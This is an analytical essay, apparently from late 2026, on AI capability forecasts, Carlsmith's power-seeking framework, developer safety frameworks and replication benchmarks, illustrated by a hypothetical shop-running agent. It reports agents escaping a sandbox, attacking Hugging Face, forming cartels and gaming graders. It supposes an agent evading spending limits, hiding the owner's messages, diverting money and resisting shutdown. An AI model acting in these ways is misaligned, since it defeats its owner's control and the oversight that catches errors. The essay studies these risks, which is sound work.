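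A miss that large suggests that progress has been faster than even people who expected rapid progress had predicted, but it also means the forecasters know their model is wrong. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not decide why the model had failed. Their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods mostly rely on METR's report, Anthropic's ratings of its own automation, or staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them. Mowshowitz, who takes the evidence just as seriously, wrote as thezvi that he puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

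This forecast relied less on time horizons than the group's earlier work, which had used them to predict when an automated coder would arrive. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The 2027 date is therefore mainly a forecast about research output, and someone could accept it without a view on how long a shop agent will last.

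Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a starker warning in lectures and a podcast that month. According to the podcaster's summary, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do, but he has also warned that it may actually take over. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as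 fast and as easily as they can.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why revenue growth is slowing if progress has doubled. This may be partly because the models behind the speed-up had not been released, so they had no customers. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 from AI experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. These dates are for a very demanding standard, an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they assume that it arrives before 2100. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's investigation began.

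| Forecaster | What has to happen | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | AI can do many software tasks that take people a month | Within five years | The trend continues and carries over to real work |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best humans without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, November 2026 | A superintelligence could overthrow the government | One chance in three within a year | No slowdown |
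| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could run a research laboratory and still be worse than a very good judge or diplomat. But the forecasters also disagree about substance, since Lifland and colleagues expect the ability to run a laboratory to lead quickly to the other abilities, and the panel evidently doesn't.

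Superforecasters did badly on the one short-term question that has already been resolved. In early May 2026, they predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos reached it that same month, according to gentic.news (2026), a small site relaying a social media post. METR had evaluated the model in March, so the forecasters were wrong about a system that already existed. This is a reason to discount their forecasts, though more so for the short term than for 2047.

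### What could slow the trend

The most serious doubt is whether companies can train models for work whose results take a long time to appear. Models did badly on METR's tests of judgment, and Transformer objects that few of METR's other tasks penalize mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead the index these forecasts extrapolate.

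Christiano replies that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, though he grants that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing. The comparison works better for AI research than for the shop, because a program can check many proofs and most AI experiments produce a number within days. There are also hints that human judgment may not stay ahead of the models. One OpenAI researcher told the company that they were still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but were not at all sure this would last.

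Long runs also cost money. Ord has suggested that the cost of reaching METR's headline horizons may be growing exponentially too, because models have become larger and write far more text for each task. If so, an agent could reach a one-month horizon on METR's chart well before ordinary users could afford to give it a month's work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, at the prices outside customers pay. For the tenth of staff who used the most, the figure was about $23,000.

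Such spending may not pay off either. In METR's speedrun test, the best agent was better value than people only up to a budget of $3,300. METR valued the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, according to The Decoder, so the agents were competitive only on a very small part of the problem. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but thought most were just adjustments to settings. Progress is hard for people too, and the two contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

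METR tested none of the models released from the summer onwards, and prices have been falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, beat its September predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. That is the company's figure for one benchmark, but Google's four Minecraft agents had already worked for 27 hours for $810, which many small businesses could pay if the result were worth it. High costs limit how many people can delegate for months at a time, but they don't stop an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing, which is roughly what an agent told to grow profits has been asked to do.

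Computing power may run short as well. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. His reasons for expecting later dates include a worldwide shortage of computing around 2028 and the possibility that models need to learn continuously, in a way that written notes can't replace. Epoch AI links the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning. Companies could multiply the computing they used for it while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

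How much a slowdown would help also depends on the starting point. If the doubling time went back to seven months at the start of 2027, agents that can already do a week's work (the first row of the table) would reach a month of work in July instead of April, so the slowdown would come too late to matter much. Agents still at 16 minutes (the last row) would reach it around the beginning of 2032 instead of in 2029.

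METR saw no evidence that limits on computing, data or algorithms would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times during the investigation, it wasn't confident in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Christiano sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. Neither statement is positive evidence that the trend will continue.

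People could also slow AI progress on purpose, so the forecasts with the earliest dates are conditional. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. If the companies did slow down, agents would keep stalling for longer, but the owner would lose that protection when the companies sped up again.

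### A date for the wrong event

Apart from Christiano's warning of a takeover, these forecasts are about completing tasks or replacing workers. A superhuman AI researcher comes closest to the shop agent, because it would have to decide for itself what to work on next. But the forecast is about whether it could choose well enough to replace people. It doesn't cover whether an agent given one sentence by a shop owner would keep finding new things to do, month after month, or would resist when the owner changed her mind.

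Agents have already persisted for both longer and shorter than their measured ability would suggest. The vending agents of 2026 kept a simulated business going for a year, although METR measures their horizons in hours or days. The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers stopped early because they had something to hand in. A longer horizon might have improved the papers without giving the agents a reason to carry on. The owner may therefore have lost the protection of stalling in a simple shop before any date in the table, but she may keep it against a slow campaign to gain control of the market until well after the last date.

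Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover depends on the systems' goals as well as their abilities. He believes that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. METR's chart of task length covers seven years of models, but there is no comparable chart of how often agents develop either tendency. His dates for a takeover therefore rest much more on judgment than the dates for when agents will complete a month of work.

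## Which capabilities would bring the classic scenario closer

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known list of what an AI would need for the classic scenario, and none of its three properties requires the system to persist for a minimum length of time. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some kind of work that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

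The planning can be brief. Carlsmith doesn't require long-term objectives, or any objective between tasks, and he counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, as a planner. He focuses on power-seeking because it makes harm hard to contain. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. For example, such an agent running a shop could waste the advertising budget, but it wouldn't try to get more money.

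In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) do treat the length of an agent's planning horizon as central. They define a "long-term planning agent" as one that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a goal better over a long period. They worry most about agents trained with reinforcement learning to maximize reward far into the future, because such an agent would have reason to protect its reward from human interference. They want regulators to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

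Planning far ahead is different from lasting a long time. A shop agent that chooses every move for its effect on next year's profit is a long-term planner, even if it crashes after three days. An agent that has restocked mugs for a year without considering anything beyond the next delivery is persistent, but its planning gives it no reason to seek power.

Carlsmith doubts that any single capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The five capabilities below are therefore best judged in combination.

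### Weeks of work without steering

OpenAI has come closest to defining persistence as a dangerous capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for severe risks, describes "long-range autonomy" as the ability to take enough actions in sequence, without human direction, to carry out a serious threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

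There is no standard test of whether an agent keeps pursuing an open-ended goal over weeks. A good one would leave the agent alone with the goal and check at intervals whether it was still pursuing it. Vending-Bench does some of this in simulation, and the best agents now get through its full simulated year. Real work still needs people. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that their research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

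"Without steering" is also ambiguous, because another AI can do the steering. During the ten-day Salesforce run, three sessions working alone on one training problem got stuck at 958 seconds per training step and never found the cause. Nijkamp and colleagues describe how a supervising session of the system then wrote six ranked hypotheses and issued new directions every thirty minutes, after which the time fell to 180 seconds. No person had to intervene, but the session doing the work was closely steered. Testing a single model would not have shown what the whole system could do.

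### Recovery with memory intact

Nijkamp and colleagues define a long run as one that lasts much longer than each of four intervals: the time it takes to fill the model's context window, the life of a process, the time between human checks, and the time between component failures. When one of these runs out, the harness has to supply what is missing. This definition is more useful than a number of days because testers can check each interval separately. They can wipe the agent's context, kill its process, ignore its messages or break one of its tools, then see whether it resumes the same job.

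A small calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that something capable of ending the run happens once a day, and that the agent recovers with probability *r*. The run then lasts an average of

1 / (1 − *r*) days.

An agent that recovers from 67% of these failures lasts about three days. At 97% it lasts about a month, and at 99.7% about eleven months. A test of ordinary length would barely show the improvement from 97% to 99.7%, since the agent would nearly always recover at either rate.

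Agents are much better at recovering from crashes than from false beliefs. A harness can restore yesterday's files without interpreting their contents, but this also restores any mistakes in them. Chen and colleagues report research showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it unless they get external feedback.

Better memory can also make an agent safer. An agent with poor memory may forget its owner's limits before it forgets the goal. The Salesforce files recorded which decisions belonged to the person in charge, and the agent read his past answers in every new session before acting. So passing this threshold removes the protection that stalling provided, but it also makes the agent more likely to remember its limits for as long as it remembers the goal.

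### Plans that include the planner

Carlsmith suggests that a strategically aware system could answer, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Current chatbots can discuss both questions at length, but Carlsmith also requires the system to use such knowledge when it chooses what to do.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds situational awareness, which it defines as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Models already show some of this awareness. Vending agents recognized that their customers were simulated, and the ExploitGym agents changed their plans because of how they thought they would be graded. This last behaviour is what Carlsmith's definition requires.

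The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published that February, says models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but were improving in relevant areas. The incidents that followed in the summer strengthen its point about improvement, but they don't overturn its judgment that systems lacked the capabilities, since people regained control each time.

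### Money, access and copies

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep running and expand, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether the model is told to do this or acts on its own initiative.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks replication into parts that researchers can test safely: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), getting the copy to run elsewhere, and keeping it running. Given ten attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but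 they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

"At least one success in ten" is a generous standard. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds at a given task 7% of the time meets it. The standard makes sense when failed attempts go unnoticed and have no consequences, because someone with ten chances then needs only one success. It would be far too generous if, for example, a bank froze the account after the second false identity.

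AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Still, an agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. More realistic evidence came in the summer of 2026, when agents in cybersecurity tests acquired working credentials and left accounts for others to use. None of the incidents described earlier shows an agent copying its own weights and supporting itself outside its developer's control.

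A shop agent could copy itself without stealing its weights by paying the same AI company for more sessions and giving each one its notes, as the harness in a long run already does. These copies would be cheap, but they would stop when the company closed the account. Copies run from stolen weights on rented machines wouldn't depend on the company. Tests of weight theft therefore measure the ability that matters most for the classic scenario. Agents gain the ability to multiply through an ordinary account much earlier, but the company can still easily cut it off.

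### Judgment without quick feedback

No major developer's framework has a separate threshold for good judgment when feedback is slow. There should be one, because many plans for gaining power depend on that kind of judgment. For example, anyone trying to take over a market has to decide whether a year of losses is an investment or a mistake while competitors react. METR's automatically scored tasks leave little room for the "sensible value judgments" such plans require, as METR says in a passage Transformer quotes.

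Models did badly when METR tested their judgment directly. Of the five capabilities, agents seem furthest from what the classic scenario needs in judgment.

It is also the hardest to train and to test. Chen and colleagues found that, across the field, a single verdict at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer, so researchers instead reward individual steps in training and score them in testing. Chen and colleagues warn that both sets of scores may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a company trained a shop agent with a rubric that favours "bold expansion" and tested it with a similar one, the agent could score well on the test for a year of expansion that ruins the shop.

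### What the developers' frameworks cover

None of the three largest Western developers has published a threshold for persistence in days, steps or success rate. The table lists the closest passages.

| Framework | Closest provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | Research categories without thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A model that outperforms top experts and runs "for extended, sustained periods" | Exploratory, with no length given |
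| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Acceleration of AI research; sabotage by AI systems with extensive access | No separate threshold for persistence |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Situational awareness and stealth that could undermine human control | No separate threshold for persistence |

The exploratory entry comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the top tier is better than the best experts and evades monitoring so well that nobody can rule out that it has escaped control. For example, it might acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. A mediocre agent that ran a shop for three years would not reach that tier because it isn't better than the best experts.

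The framework's general definition of loss of control is broader and includes conduct that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that threatened a supplier for money could meet that part of the definition within an hour. But the framework defines severe harm as harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it isn't meant to protect a small business from losing money.

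Before 2025, "model autonomy" was one of the main categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company split it into three parts and kept only self-improvement at the top level. To qualify for that level, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that the threat models for the other two parts weren't mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly disagreed, pointing out that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that RepliBench had come out the same week.

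His complaint looks stronger now than it did in 2025, but OpenAI had a reason for caution. Persistence is hard to measure before a model's release because a customer can put the model into a better harness the next day. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem by treating a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may later do. To apply a persistence threshold, testers would have to run the model in the best harness they could build and repeat the test as harnesses improved.

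Anthropic once came closer to a threshold based on task length. Its original 2023 policy checked for early signs of self-replication using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Later versions put more weight on AI research. The newest version Anthropic lists, 3.2 from April 2026, strengthened outside review of the company's risk reports. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, also had a threshold for a model that could gather resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware, but the 2025 version no longer includes that threshold.

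In August 2026 OpenAI said it was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing limits that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Carlsmith lists hacking among the kinds of work that bring power, so at least one model now comes close to having his first property, regardless of how persistent it is.

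### The same instruction, read two ways

A capable agent is not necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has six premises, and only the first is about whether it is feasible to build such systems. In 2021 he gave that premise a 65% chance of coming true by 2070. He gave the others 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the ones before it, which makes the overall probability about 5%. Taking the first premise for granted raises this only to about 8%, so most of the doubt in those estimates was about what such systems would try to do and whether people would stop them. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

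One of his 40% figures was for the premise that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The shop owner's instruction shows why this is a separate question. A sensible employee told to "keep growing the profits" would use legal, ordinary methods, stay within the budget, and call before doing anything drastic. An unbounded optimizer given the same instruction would use any means to raise profits.

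The two agents would behave almost identically at low ability. Let *V* be the most profit the agent could expect from any plan it can carry out, and *W* the most it could expect from a plan the owner would accept. The difference *V* − *W* is what the agent could gain by ignoring her wishes. If it can do little except photograph kettles and test prices, its best plan is one she would accept, so *V* equals *W* and both agents do the same work. Once it can fake invoices or break into a competitor's systems without being caught, *V* may be far larger than *W*. Good behaviour therefore tells the owner a lot about an agent's disposition only when the agent could profit from cheating.

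OpenAI wants its models to read instructions as a sensible employee would. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 revision of the company's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. The revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the rules and asks models to work out what people mean and value instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new rules, so a shop owner can't assume that her agent already follows them.

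The disposition also includes a willingness to stop. The employee stops when the owner tells him to, and when the next improvement isn't worth the trouble. If the shop earns $4,000 a month and another week of haggling with a supplier would add $5, he does something more useful instead. An optimizer that counts only profit keeps haggling as long as the expected gain is above zero. To test for this, researchers could give an agent a good result and a large unspent budget, then see whether it keeps going. They could also tell it to stop when stopping would lower its score.

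### Does long training make agents maximize?

Training for long tasks plausibly strengthens an agent's disposition to maximize, because reinforcement learning rewards results. An agent that gives up at an obstacle gets no reward, while one that finds a way round it does, so training makes workarounds more common. Unless something also penalizes forbidden workarounds, the agent has no reason to treat a rule differently from a broken link. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting past a sandbox that had stopped its predecessors, as we would expect if this is right. The models in BioBlue drifted into raising one quantity without limit, though nobody had asked them to.

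Cohen and colleagues would expect the problem to get worse as training rewards results further in the future. An agent whose score depends on the next year has much more to gain from controlling money, or the person who grants the reward, than one whose score depends on the next hour.

Training agents on long tasks may not bring the classic scenario closer. A developer pays for every hour of a training run, so it has reason to reward an agent for finishing within a budget and then stopping. The agents that wrote the two rejected research papers stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A developer can also score an agent's steps as well as its results, and so penalize a lie to a supplier even when the lie makes money. Practice at long tasks could produce a system that plans hard during a task and has no objectives afterwards, which Carlsmith's definition allows for.

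Differences between models of similar strength also suggest that a model's capability doesn't determine its disposition. GPT-5.5 is a capable agent, yet it refused every cartel in the vending contests.

Present evidence suggests that training has made agents less likely to give up on an unfinished task, but not clearly more likely to pursue further goals once they finish. That is somewhat reassuring for a person who asks for a compiler, because that task can be finished. The shop owner's instruction to "keep growing the profits" can't be, so an agent reluctant to abandon unfinished work will keep going even if it seeks nothing beyond the task. Her agent differs from an unbounded optimizer only if it still respects her limits when they get in the way of growing profits.

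### The shop at three levels

Suppose first that the owner's agent fails within days. It improves the product pages, doubles the price of teapots, and on the third day wrongly concludes that the shop has closed. This resembles the classic scenario only in the wording of the goal. The agent may have signed the owner up for an expensive advertising contract or ordered too many kettles. Those commitments outlast the agent, but it can't build on them. A spending limit and a backup would deal with most of the harm.

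Next year's agent is reliable for a month. The owner checks the profit figure every Monday, so if the agent takes 200 actions a day, it takes 1,400 between checks. It negotiates thirty days' credit from a supplier, opens an account with a delivery company, and saves passwords so that it can log in each morning. It is pursuing Bostrom's instrumental goals in an innocent form, since a human manager would acquire the same things. But the agent's disposition now begins to matter. When it reaches its advertising limit, an agent with a good disposition asks the owner for more money and shows her last month's sales, while one with a bad disposition splits the payments so that they don't appear as advertising.

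Unlike the optimizer, this agent isn't hard to stop, because the owner knows roughly what it does and can still run the shop without it.

The third agent has worked well for eight months, so its owner no longer reads the Monday figure. It pays for its own model use out of the shop's revenue and renews its own hosting. Suppliers know only its email address, and nobody else has the passwords. When the owner decides to close the shop, switching off the agent would leave forty orders unfilled and lock her out of two accounts. The agent has resources, a continuing operation and some protection against shutdown without having resisted anyone.

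What the agent does next depends on its disposition. The sensible employee would have sent the owner a list of the passwords months ago and would now wind up the orders. An optimizer would treat the closure as the loss of all future profit, and might delay it by hiding her message from the suppliers or moving money to an account she can't see. But one shop's revenue doesn't buy much power. To go from obstructing its owner to anything like the paperclip story, the agent would also need the advanced capability Carlsmith describes, and enough judgment to succeed against banks, police and AI companies trying to stop it.

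An agent that can run for a month may need no new ability to run for eight. If a careless owner stops checking in the second week, the agent already runs unsupervised for the rest of the month. Nijkamp and colleagues treat the interval between a person's visits as one of the things a long-running agent must survive. The owner can also shorten that interval to improve safety.

### Would anyone notice?

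Narayanan and Kapoor expect an overly literal system to fail early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

The record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Claudius's delusions, the simulated cartels and the speedrun submission all became known before anyone had given such agents control of anything vital. OpenAI's response to the speedrun incident also followed the process they describe.

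But their filter catches agents that misunderstand their assignment, and agents that understand it and overstep it anyway are more worrying. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside their assignment. Such an agent can pass every test of common sense and still break the rules when it has something to gain. Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that a capable enough planner may recognize a safety test and behave well until it is over, so a test that is safe to run won't show how the planner behaves at other times. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that agents may deceive, but they treat this as an engineering problem and put more trust in defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, which would help whatever the agent's motives were. For the shop, such defences would include a bank that blocks unusual payments and a password that the agent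 doesn't have.

Their argument also assumes that people extend trust in stages. Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that individuals start using AI for serious work long before institutions approve it. The shop owner, for example, gave the agent her payment account on the first day. In the summer's incidents, the agents found access that nobody had granted, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

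People may disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold, even a written one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared METR's November report, an outside investigation, with Anthropic's published policy. She concluded that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in AI research appeared to have been crossed already. Persistence has no written threshold, and it can increase through a better model, a better harness or a less attentive owner.

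Close monitoring would help, but it costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that has just had a serious incident will pay that. But a shop owner whose agent has begun to recover from nearly all its failures sees fewer error messages and a steady profit, so they have little reason to start paying for more supervision.
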